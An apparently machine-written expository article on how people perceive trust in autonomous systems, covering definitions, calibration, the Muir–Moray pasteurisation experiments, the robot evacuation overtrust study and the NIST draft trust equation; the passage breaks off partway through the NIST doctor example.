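# Trust in autonomous systems as a perceived property: accountability, transparency, predictability, quality and credibility

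## What trust in an autonomous system consists of

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, robot vacuum cleaners and software agents that carry out tasks for people. People who use these systems or share a road with them have to decide how much to depend on them, and most know little about how they work. Psychologists, engineers and management scholars study this decision as a question of trust.

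Trusting an autonomous system too much or too little can be harmful. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and machines, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. The review also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both groups acted on their perception of a machine, which can differ from what the machine can do. Much of what people perceive falls under five properties: accountability, transparency, predictability, quality and credibility.

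A passenger's first ride in a driverless taxi involves all five properties. She may wonder who would answer for a crash, since there is no driver to blame, and this is a judgement of accountability. A screen shows nearby cars and cyclists and the route ahead, and she judges the car's transparency by whether she can tell what it is doing and why. When a van blocks the lane, she guesses whether the car will wait or pull round it, and after a few such guesses she has an idea of how predictable it is. She judges the quality of its driving by how smoothly it brakes and how much room it leaves beside a cyclist. She has also read the operator's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, and she judges its credibility when she decides whether to believe it.

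She could be wrong about any of these. A car that brakes smoothly may still have a poor crash record, and an operator that looks evasive may be under a strict legal duty to pay.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much later work starts from a definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper about people who work together. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, the person or group deciding whether to trust. The trustor is willing whether or not they can watch or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. The taxi passenger risks her safety, while someone watching a video of the same ride risks nothing and so has no need to trust.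 The paper also distinguishes trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it, such as getting into the car.

Lee and See applied the idea to machines, but defined trust as an attitude, which comes one step before willingness. In their definition, trust is the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They based the change on a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that sequence: using the system, following its advice or leaving it in charge. It also depends on factors other than trust, such as workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller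 but have no time to switch it on.

People also rely on things they distrust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of users who accept an app's privacy policy knowing that the company may share their data, because the service is too useful to give up. A passenger who distrusts driverless taxis may likewise take one at two in the morning because no other car is free. Counts of rides or accepted recommendations therefore measure reliance, and anyone who treats them as measures of trust must first rule out other explanations.

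*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as a user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a scenario with some risk and uncertainty. Belief, attitude and willingness are successive steps, with belief the earliest, and a working definition can cover all three: trust is a trustor's willingness to depend on a system under risk, based on expectations of how it will behave.

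More usefully, every definition in their proposal names a user *u*, a system *s* and a scenario *r*, so a system's trustworthiness depends on the user and the scenario. A system is trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy overall when it does so in every scenario within its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for. For example, a taxi that works on dry streets but fails in snow is trustworthy for a summer ride, but it is not trustworthy overall if its operational design domain includes snow.

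Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Let T(*u*, *s*, *r*) stand for the level of trust and W(*u*, *s*, *r*) for the level of trustworthiness, both on the same scale. Trust is calibrated when T = W. Overtrust means T > W, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) means T < W.

This has two difficulties. First, a system either meets a set of requirements or doesn't, while calibration compares levels, so the comparison needs a further scale, such as the share of rides on which the car meets every requirement. Second, Liebherr and colleagues count trust in a system as calibrated only when it is calibrated for all users in all scenarios. A single nervous passenger in a safe car would break that condition, so it is more an ideal than a test a product could be expected to pass.

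Lee and See add that trust that is about right on average can still have poor resolution or low specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a passenger trusts an excellent car and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. It is low if a passenger trusts the car equally for motorway driving and parking, at noon and in fog.

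### How people form a judgement

A system affects a trustor's trust through perceived trustworthiness, which is the trustor's own judgement of how trustworthy the system is. Schlicker and Langer (2021), in *Towards Warranted Trust*, assume that nobody has direct access to a system's actual trustworthiness. People infer it from cues, things they notice and take as signs, such as an error, an explanation, a brand name or a certificate. Engineers have better evidence but also have to infer trustworthiness, because a crash rate over past miles is only evidence about future ones.

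Their model makes the accuracy of the inference depend on four conditions, and a failure at any of them can spoil it:

- Relevance: the cue has to bear on trustworthiness. Smooth braking may say more about comfort than about the risk of a crash.
- Availability: the cue has to be there for the trustor. A crash record that the operator keeps to itself cannot inform anyone's judgement.
- Detection: she has to notice it. The screen may show a pedestrian whom the car has seen while the passenger is reading her messages.
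- Utilisation: she has to draw the right conclusion. A sudden stop may look like a fault when the car has reacted to a child she did not see.

A designer can work directly on the first two conditions, which concern the system, while the others concern the person. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) extends the model from one person to many. In the extended model, each trustor's assessment can spread to others and serve them as a cue. Someone who has never been in a driverless car may already have a firm opinion from a friend, who got it from the news.

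Trustors also differ in how willing they are to trust before they encounter any cues. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity to trust, a stable general willingness that matters most when a person has no information about the other party. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues studied how people judge a medical AI system and found that trust ranged from completely absent to completely present, with many participants trusting the system conditionally. Participants had different benchmarks and naive theories of how the technology works, and they looked for different cues. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the system also strongly influenced their assessments.

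Perceptions of a system can still be measured. Liebherr and colleagues list nine questionnaires. One of them, a 12-item scale of trust between people and automation, has respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. Another, the 19-item TiA scale, has six subscales. Those for reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, and the developers' intentions roughly match quality, transparency, predictability and credibility, but none of the six concerns accountability. Researchers can also record behaviour, such as how often people comply with a system's advice and how long they take to decide, or bodily signs such as skin conductance, heart rate variability and gaze direction. Questionnaires work best before and after use because they interrupt the task, while behavioural measures work only during use. A change in skin conductance shows arousal, which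 can accompany trust or anxiety, so researchers need to know the context to interpret it.

Nobody can tell from a system's specification how much people will trust it. People may trust two taxis of the same design quite differently if one operator has a good reputation and the other has just been in the news for a crash. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that anyone discussing trust should first establish whose trust they mean and whether it is subjective or objective. In a passage that the Naval Postgraduate School reprints in *T&E of AI and Autonomy*, Tate calls it "simply wrong" to believe that designers can build any important kind of trust into a system through design choices and testing, and says that every such kind takes further deliberate action. Design and testing can make a system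 trustworthy, but people still have to find out that it is.

### The five properties and what can be tested

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain what the system did, answer questions about it and face consequences. It applies after the event, and it can be hard to arrange when one firm makes the sensors, another writes the software and a third runs the fleet.

Transparency means that the right people can find out what the system is doing, how and why. Those people vary with the situation. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know why it has stopped, and a crash investigator wants its log.

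Predictability means that the trustor can correctly anticipate what the system will do next, whether or not the system performs well. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag drives badly, but it is predictable to anyone who has seen it do so twice.

Quality is how well the system performs its task, including how safely and reliably. These aims can conflict. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) notes that many safety properties of a self-driving vehicle are at their best when it is stationary, but a stationary vehicle is useless as transport.

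Credibility is how believable the trustor finds the system, its outputs and the claims of those behind it. Mayer and colleagues trace one account of it to the Yale studies of persuasion in the 1950s, in which Hovland, Janis and Kelley found that credibility depended on a speaker's expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. A company that publishes crash figures for its own driverless taxis has the relevant expertise, but it also has some motive to lie about them.

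Each property has a perceived form, which a researcher can measure by asking people to rate a statement, and a counterpart that a tester can check without relying on people's opinions.

| Property | Perceived form, as a statement a passenger could rate | Testable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | "If this car hurt me, someone would have to answer for it." | A legal duty on a named body to answer; complete logs of what led up to a crash |
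| Transparency | "I can tell what the car is doing and why." | Whether each group can get the information it needs, for example on the graded levels of the standard IEEE P7001 |
| Predictability | "I know what it will do next." | How often people's forecasts of the next manoeuvre turn out right |
| Quality | "It drives well." | Crash rate per mile; average time between failures |
| Credibility | "I believe what the company tells me about it." | Whether the company's claims agree with independent test results |

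Much of what can be tested about accountability and credibility lies outside the machine, in law and in the conduct of a company, so an engineer who inspects only the car will miss it. Devitt makes a similar point about honesty, which may be a fair demand on a system's designers and corporate representatives, who can report its technical workings to regulators, but is perhaps not crucial for the system itself. Testing predictability requires people to forecast what the car will do, because a car may behave with perfect regularity under a rule that no passenger could guess.

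How much each property matters depends on the system's use and on who is judging it. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, compares the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor, where almost nothing matters except reliability, with a coffee maker that a buyer may return because of its colour. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot vacuum cleaner. In this analysis, the owner cares that it cleans, returns to its dock and does not leak pictures of the home, and hardly thinks about accountability, while a certification agency wants audit trails.

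### Older lists of the same things

Researchers have categorized the grounds for trust many times. Mayer and colleagues identified three perceived characteristics of the trusted party. Ability is skill within a domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor apart from any profit, and integrity is adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable. They held that a perceived lack of any one could undermine trust.

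For trust in machines, Lee and See used three bases that Lee and Moray had proposed in 1992: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers made it and whether people use it as intended). Lee and See sorted fourteen earlier lists under these headings.

Sheridan lists seven objective attributes: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, explication of intent, familiarity and dependence. The last two describe the user. He also lists six subjective attributes, taken from the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which include care, fairness and loyalty. Chance and colleagues reviewed over 60 papers and standards and grouped the qualities they found into eight categories, from the more objective (functionality, reliability) to the more subjective (regulatability, ethics).

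The lists line up with the five properties roughly as follows.

| | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Sheridan, objective list | Chance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Ability | Performance | Statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness | Functionality, reliability, robustness |
| Predictability | Consistency, as part of integrity | Performance or process | Explication of intent, understandability | Reliability |
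| Transparency | Openness, under integrity or benevolence | Process | Understandability | Regulatability |
| Credibility | Words that match actions (integrity); no motive to lie (benevolence) | Purpose, in part | No entry | "Reputable", under reliability |
| Accountability | No entry | No entry | No entry | Security |

Quality appears in every column, but sources classify predictability differently. Lee and See include it in performance in their text but place it under process when they sort an older list from Jennings. Sheridan treats it as close to understandability, since a user who understands how a machine works can foresee what it will do. Chance and colleagues count "predictable" as a word for reliability. Cutter's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics* reports a list in which predictability has its own heading, next to competence, benevolence and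 integrity. This confusion is a good reason to keep predictability separate, and Mayer and colleagues give another. They describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody risks bringing him bad news. Predictability removes uncertainty, but whether it raises trust depends on what the trustor has learned to expect.

Accountability is the hardest property to classify. Chance and colleagues put it under security, with confidentiality and authenticity, which suggests they mean it in the narrow computing sense of tracing an action to whoever performed it. Neither of Sheridan's two lists includes it, although he compares his objective attributes with an earlier set by Muir and Moray that ends with responsibility. Mayer and colleagues come close to excluding it from trust. They argue that people can cooperate without trust if an outside authority will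 punish bad conduct, because the threat of punishment means they are no longer vulnerable. On that view, a passenger who rides because the operator would have to pay for a crash is relying on the courts and need not trust the car.

The argument is sound only if accountability removes the risk. For a taxi passenger it removes only part of it, because compensation does not undo an injury and she still depends on the car to avoid one. Accountability also gives her a reason to expect care from the people who build and run the car, and trust rests on expectations of that kind. Lee and See report that people similarly trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Even Mayer and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes one author, Dasgupta, who counted a credible threat of punishment among the sources of trust.

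Máté and colleagues leave benevolence and integrity out of their model, arguing that a system cannot intend good or be honest as a person can. Sheridan expects people to trust machines more and more as they trust one another, and so to judge them on care or fairness, though he offers this as a concept without data. The two positions are compatible because Máté and colleagues describe what a tester could find in the system, while Sheridan describes what a user may see in it. The company behind a machine does have intentions, and passengers are largely judging that company when they judge credibility and accountability.

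None of these works presents accountability, transparency, predictability, quality and credibility as a single list, and neither does any of the twenty framings of trustworthiness that Máté and colleagues compare in their review of 128 works. The review found no agreed taxonomy in the field. The five are a selection from a large literature, and a different selection would be defensible. Privacy and fairness are the most obvious omissions.

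### How the properties affect one another

The five properties are distinct, but some of them cause others or provide evidence for them. Transparency is the clearest example. A screen that shows what the sensors have detected does not improve a car's driving, but it can reveal whether the driving is good or bad and help people anticipate the car's next move. Máté and colleagues cite work by TaheriNejad and others who argue that explanations raise trust by making a system more predictable, even though they do not make it more dependable. Accountability acts more slowly. A company has a motive to prevent crashes if it will have to pay for them, and to keep its statements accurate if it will have to answer for them. Credibility determines how much any claim about the car's quality is worth to someone who has never been in it.

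Lee and See describe such links as inferences that people draw in both directions. A user infers how a machine works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. A user who knows the designers' intention can also infer what performance to expect. If these inferences conflict with each other or with what the user sees, she trusts the machine less.

A single event can affect several of the five judgements, so they cannot simply be added up. This makes trust hard to write as an equation. For example, a passenger who sees on the screen that the car has spotted a cyclist early may think better of its transparency, predictability and quality all at once. Lee and See cite research on human relationships that found trust fairly stable when it had several bases but volatile when it had only one. They suggest that this is why trust in automation sometimes looks robust and at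 other times collapses.

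## How closely trust follows performance: a simulated dairy plant and a fire drill

Quality is the easiest of the five properties to vary in a laboratory. A researcher can make a machine fail on purpose, ask people how much they trust it, and see whether they keep using it. In one such experiment, operators of a simulated dairy plant lost trust in a pump because of errors that did not harm the plant's output. But in another, people in a staged fire followed a guide robot even though it had led them badly a few minutes earlier.

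### Muir's definition of trust

Bonnie Muir, who studied how operators supervise automatic machinery, argued that two operators can trust identical machines differently because each acts on her own expectations.

Her 1994 definition makes this explicit. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as a sum of three expectations:

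Tᵢⱼ = Eᵢ(persistence) + Eᵢ(technical competence of *j*) + Eᵢ(fiduciary responsibility of *j*)

Here *i* is the person who trusts, *j* is the machine or person she trusts, and E is an expectation. Muir took the three terms from Barber's work on trust between people.

- Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will hold. An operator expects steam to heat milk today as it did yesterday, and expects people and computers to behave decently.
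- Technical competence is the expectation that *j* will do its job well.
- Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that *j* will meet its duties, including any duty to put other people's interests before its own. A client expects this of a lawyer. For a pump it means little more than doing the task it was designed for.

Muir added that trust "is related to, but is not necessarily isomorphic with" objective measures of these properties, so a person's expectations need not match the facts. Every expectation *E* belongs to a particular person *i*, so two people can trust the same machine *j* to different degrees.

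Muir also doubted that simple addition was right. If the terms are only added, high marks for responsibility can compensate for a complete lack of competence, and an operator would have some trust in a pump that never works. She proposed a longer version that gives each expectation its own weight and adds terms that multiply the expectations together, so responsibility can count for less when competence is low.

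### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996) tested these ideas in *Trust in automation. Part II* with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation to repeat the experiment, and describes how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*.

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator's task is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, because an empty vat shuts down the plant. She always controls the steam by hand, but she can either set the pump's rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller.

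The experimenters gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made the pump run at a different rate from the one requested, while a display fault made the screen show the wrong rate. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine combinations. In Lee's version, a constant fault added 10% and a variable fault added random error. After every run, participants marked their trust in the pump on a line from "none at all" to "extremely high".

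Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. In this respect it followed quality. But any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance. This is partly reasonable, because an operator who sees a small unexplained error learns something about how well the pump is built, and the next error may waste some milk. But if she lowers her rating for an error that didn't affect the result, the rating measures more than the pump's output.

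When operators distrusted one function of a component, they also came to trust another function of the same component less. For example, an operator who noticed an error in the pump's display might begin to doubt the pump's control as well. Operators' distrust did not extend to a separate automatic component in the same plant.

Lee's replication is a clearer example of trust not following performance, though its sample was tiny. She recruited twelve male students in Japan and excluded three who let the plant crash, which left nine. Display faults had no significant effect on their production scores but did affect trust. The average trust rating was about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a variable display fault. Control faults changed the scores but had no significant overall effect on trust. These operators responded to what the screen showed them and largely missed the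 faults that reduced their output. In interviews, nine of the original twelve said they had noticed errors, but they could not tell control faults from display faults. With nine people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of control faults on trust.

### The order in which predictability, dependability and faith matter

Muir expected the grounds for trust to change with experience, and borrowed a sequence from research by Rempel and colleagues on close relationships. An operator would first judge the machine's predictability, meaning whether it acts consistently, and then its dependability, meaning how far she can rely on it as a whole. Finally, she would develop faith, an expectation that the machine will cope with situations for which she has no evidence.

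Muir and Moray found the opposite order. Of the three judgements, faith best predicted overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. This may be because a newcomer has not yet seen enough of the machine to know whether it is consistent. She has to start from a general belief about how such machines perform and can only replace it with observations later.

Lee found instead that dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points she examined, from the operators' first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. It accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust. She then repeated the plant experiment with engineering students and ran another study in a driving simulator, and dependability was again the best predictor of initial trust. Among the engineering students, however, faith became the best predictor once they felt they understood how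 the plant's subsystems worked.

Lee suggests that people have changed since Muir and Moray ran their experiments, when automation was much less common. Their operators left the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time, compared with 64% in the replication. She also mentions differences between the two simulations and between the participants' cultures.

The wording of the questions may explain more than any of these. To measure dependability, the questionnaire asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", and to measure overall trust it asked how far she trusted the pump. Most people would take these as nearly the same question, so similar answers are unsurprising. The answers on predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated at two of the four points that the statistical analysis could not properly separate them. Neither order is well established,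 but both studies support the view that when operators first encountered a machine, their trust was not based mainly on how consistently they thought it behaved.

### A model of trust from one trial to the next

An average rating doesn't show how trust falls and recovers. John Lee and Neville Moray studied these changes in 1992 with a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Trust depended on whether a fault had occurred and on performance, which Lee and Moray measured as the plant's total output divided by its total input.

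It also depended on the past. Trust fell lowest when a fault first appeared and then recovered somewhat while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, an equation that uses values from the previous trial to help predict the current one:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial *t*, P(t) is performance, and F(t) records faults, which in the example below is 1 if a fault occurs and 0 otherwise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The constant φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ determine how the previous trial's performance and faults affect current trust. The last term, a(t), is random noise.

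The following numbers are made up to show how the equation works and do not come from the experiment. Let φ₁ = 0.6, A₁ = 5, φ₂ = −0.2, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = −0.4, and ignore the noise. The equation becomes:

T(t) = 0.6T(t−1) + 5P(t) − P(t−1) − 2F(t) + 0.8F(t−1)

If the plant has been running without faults at a performance of 0.8, trust stays at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 5 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 8.

In trial 1 the pump develops a fault and performance drops to 0.5. Trust falls to 4.8 + 2.5 − 0.8 − 2 = 4.5.

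If the fault is gone in trial 2 and performance returns to 0.8, trust rises to 2.7 + 4 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 7. In trial 3 it reaches 4.2 + 4 − 0.8 = 7.4. The pump now performs as well as it did before the fault, but the operator still trusts it less because her current trust depends partly on her earlier, lower trust.

If the fault continues but the operator learns to work around it and gets performance back to 0.8 in trial 2, trust rises only to 2.7 + 4 − 0.5 − 2 + 0.8 = 5 and stays there.

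| Trial | Performance | Trust if the fault clears | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.0 |

In the last column, as in Lee and Moray's result, trust is lowest at the start of the fault and recovers only partially. The column also shows how a harmless error can reduce trust. From trial 2 onwards the plant produces as much as it did before the fault, but F is a separate term in the equation, so the fault continues to lower the operator's trust in the pump.

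Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model gives no reason why these influences should simply add up. Anyone applying it to another machine also has to decide what counts as performance and what counts as a fault. This is fairly easy for a pump but much harder for a driverless taxi, because a sudden stop may be a fault or a sensible reaction.

### From stated trust to reliance

The plant experiments recorded both what operators said and what they did. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand if they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

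Both habits cut an operator off from evidence that could correct her judgment of the pump. If she trusts the pump, she watches it less and may miss the first signs of a fault. If she distrusts it and runs it by hand, she doesn't see how well the automatic controller would have done.

Jieun Lee found a weaker link between trust and use, with a correlation of 0.31. This means that only about a tenth of the variation in use goes along with trust (0.31 squared). Three of her participants ran the pump entirely by hand and another three left it on automatic throughout, although they all had the same plant. She describes the automatic group's trust as significantly higher, but her own test gives a probability above 0.4 that chance alone would produce such a difference. The difference is therefore not significant by any usual standard, and the trust ratings do not reliably explain why the two groups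 ran the pump differently.

Self-confidence is probably part of the explanation. John Lee (1992) ran four plant experiments for his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. A model combining operators' trust, confidence in their own manual control and individual biases towards manual or automatic control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. These biases matched their general attitudes towards automation. His figures are not directly comparable with Jieun Lee's, because his model also used each operator's past ratings and allowed for individual bias, but they suggest that trust alone is a poor predictor of how much operators use automation.

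Gao and Lee later expressed the idea as a subtraction, in a model that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

An operator who rates her trust in the automatic pump at 7 and her confidence in her own skill at 8 will tend to run the pump by hand. If her trust falls to 5, she will still tend to run it by hand. If her self-confidence is 3 instead, the same fall in trust leaves her using the automatic pump, because she still trusts it more than herself. Evidence can therefore change an operator's trust without changing her reliance, as long as her trust does not cross her level of self-confidence.

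### The evacuation experiment

In the plant, operators could take over from the pump whenever they liked. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied people who had to decide quickly whether to follow a robot in what looked like an emergency.

Each participant first followed the robot to a meeting room, with no sign of danger. The robot led half of them there efficiently, but with the other half it navigated badly and took a roundabout route. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participant left the room, the robot was pointing towards an exit she had not used before. She could follow its directions or leave by the way she had come in.

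All 26 participants followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people who had seen it navigate badly to ignore it. The team then tried other kinds of failure in small exploratory groups. In one group, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

With only thirteen people in each condition, the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect of the bad navigation. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, there would still be about a one in eighteen chance that all thirteen people would follow it (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The experiment is good evidence that most people in this situation follow the robot, but weaker evidence that its earlier performance made no difference.

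### Why people may have followed the robot

The robot carried a sign that identified it as an emergency guide. The researchers told CBS News that participants probably saw it as an authority figure, and one researcher, Alan Wagner, said that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do. On this account, participants trusted the robot because of its role. They may have assumed that whoever put it in the building had first given it the location of the exits. Because that assumption is about the people who deployed the robot, seeing it guide them badly to a meeting room once does little to disprove it.

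Stress and time pressure may also have mattered. According to CBS News, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. This fits the subtraction above. Smoke makes a person less sure she can find her own way out, so a robot she trusts only moderately may still seem the better choice. Her trust might have fallen after the robot navigated badly, and she would still have followed it.

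A more sceptical explanation is that participants did not believe they were in danger. They knew they had volunteered for a study and could reasonably expect a university not to expose them to a real fire. Someone who thinks the smoke is part of the experiment may follow the robot out of curiosity or because she thinks the experimenters want her to. She would be risking nothing, so following the robot would not count as trust. Jieun Lee acknowledges the same weakness in the plant experiments. Her participants knew that a simulated plant could not hurt them, and they received no bonus or penalty based on how well they ran it.

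The robot's bad navigation may also have been poor evidence about whether to follow it to an exit. It took a strange route to the meeting room but got there. A participant could fairly conclude that the robot was slow or clumsy and still think it knew where the exits were. If so, following it was not obviously overtrust. This explanation works less well for the dark room, where the robot's directions looked wrong when people had to choose.

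These explanations are compatible, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A repeat of the experiment could test some of them by removing the sign from half the robots or by asking participants to rate their trust just before the alarm. If the ratings fell but participants still behaved the same way, that would show that they had learned from the bad navigation but did not act on what they had learned.

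### Later evacuation studies

The researchers still treat the result as overtrust. In a talk about this work, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) says that people tend to rely on robots when they should not, which may put them at greater risk.

Researchers have had difficulty making emergencies both convincing and safe in follow-up studies. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system for this purpose and acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people during a physical evacuation with a robot guide and used the video to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next. Such models can help in designing a robot that people can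 keep up with, but they may not show whether people follow because they trust the robot or because they are playing along, since the path may be the same in both cases.

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in the team's earlier simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. This limits how far the 2016 result extends, because a person alone with a robot in a smoky corridor has few other cues, while someone in a crowded building can see where everybody else is going.

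### When evidence of performance changes trust

The plant operators and the evacuees had different opportunities to learn. An operator in Lee and Moray's experiment saw the pump operate in 60 trials and rated it after each one. Every fault occurred in the same task she was about to give the pump again. The evacuee saw the robot guide her badly once, then had a few seconds to decide whether to follow it in a different task with higher apparent stakes. She also had to work out for herself whether a poor route to a meeting room was evidence that the robot would be wrong about fire exits.

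The two situations also differed in what people could do if they doubted the machine. Switching the pump to manual control took the operator some effort, but she had practised it. People who left the robot had to find their own way through smoke.

Evidence of poor performance is therefore most likely to change people's trust when they can see it, it concerns the task they are about to hand over, and they have time to interpret it. It changes their behaviour only if they also have enough confidence in an alternative. The exploratory groups in the evacuation study are consistent with this, though they were too small to prove it. A wrong turn on the way to the meeting room did not stop anyone from following the robot, but some people hesitated or left on their own when it directed them to a dark room during the emergency.

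## Writing perceived trust as an equation: the NIST draft of 2021

Operators of the simulated dairy plant had little to judge a pump on except how well it worked. A doctor using diagnostic software has more to consider, such as how accurate it is, whether it can explain a diagnosis and who answers for a mistake. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) combines such judgements in a single equation. The paper is a draft report (NISTIR 8332) written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards.

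Stanton and Jensen argue that trustworthiness is something the trustor perceives and does not directly reflect the system's characteristics. They cite Muir's observation that some people used automated banking machines and others did not, although the machines were the same for everyone.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use the word "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for someone's perception of it. Stanton and Jensen mean the perception, but they accept that a system also has an actual trustworthiness.

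NIST invited comments on the draft until 30 July 2021 and withdrew it on 4 January 2023. Neither the withdrawal notice nor NIST's *AI User Trust* page, which the agency keeps for historical purposes, explains the withdrawal. The notice names no replacement, and the page describes the project as groundwork for later research on measuring trust. About three weeks after the withdrawal, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines for organisations that build or use AI. According to National Law Review, the framework's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI overlaps heavily with the draft's list. NIST may have withdrawn the draft to avoid having two lists in circulation, but this is a guess.

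### How the equation works

The equation describes a user *u* who interacts with a system *s* in a context *a*. Her trust is the product of two numbers:

T(*u*, *s*, *a*) = UTP(*u*) × PST(*u*, *s*, *a*)

UTP is user trust potential, the user's general readiness to trust AI systems. Stanton and Jensen suggest that it depends on attributes such as personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with AI. PST is perceived system trustworthiness. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their product does too, and it represents the likelihood that the user will trust the system to do a particular thing. A user with a UTP of 0 distrusts every AI system, while one with a UTP of 1 trusts each system exactly as far as she perceives it to be trustworthy.

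Perceived system trustworthiness is itself a product:

PST = UX × PTT

UX is user experience, which mostly means how easy and satisfying the system is to use. PTT is perceived technical trustworthiness, the user's judgement of nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. It is a weighted sum over the nine:

PTT = Σ *p*₍c₎ × *s*₍c₎

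The weight *p*₍c₎ is the pertinence of characteristic *c*, or how much it matters to the user in this context. She rates each characteristic, for example from 1 to 10, and divides each rating by the total of all nine so that the weights add up to 1. The other factor, *s*₍c₎, is sufficiency, or how good the system is on that characteristic given the risk:

*s*₍c₎ = *m*₍c₎ / *r*₍a₎

Here *m*₍c₎ is the measured value of the characteristic, such as 90% accuracy, and *r*₍a₎ is the risk the user perceives in the context. A user who perceives more risk therefore finds the same measured value less sufficient.

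Of the nine characteristics, accountability is listed by name, explainability is part of transparency, and accuracy, reliability, resiliency and safety are aspects of quality. Credibility and predictability are not on the list. The omission of predictability is odd, because Stanton and Jensen give the unpredictability of AI as a main reason users have to trust it at all.

### The doctor and the student

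Stanton and Jensen illustrate the equation with two users. The first is a doctor in a critical care unit who receives diagnoses from an AI system and rates the risk at 10 out of 10. The table shows her ratings, the system's measured values, and the weights, both as printed in the draft and as calculated from the formula. Her ratings add up to 65, so a rating of 9 should give a weight of 9/65, or 0.138, but the draft has 0.12.

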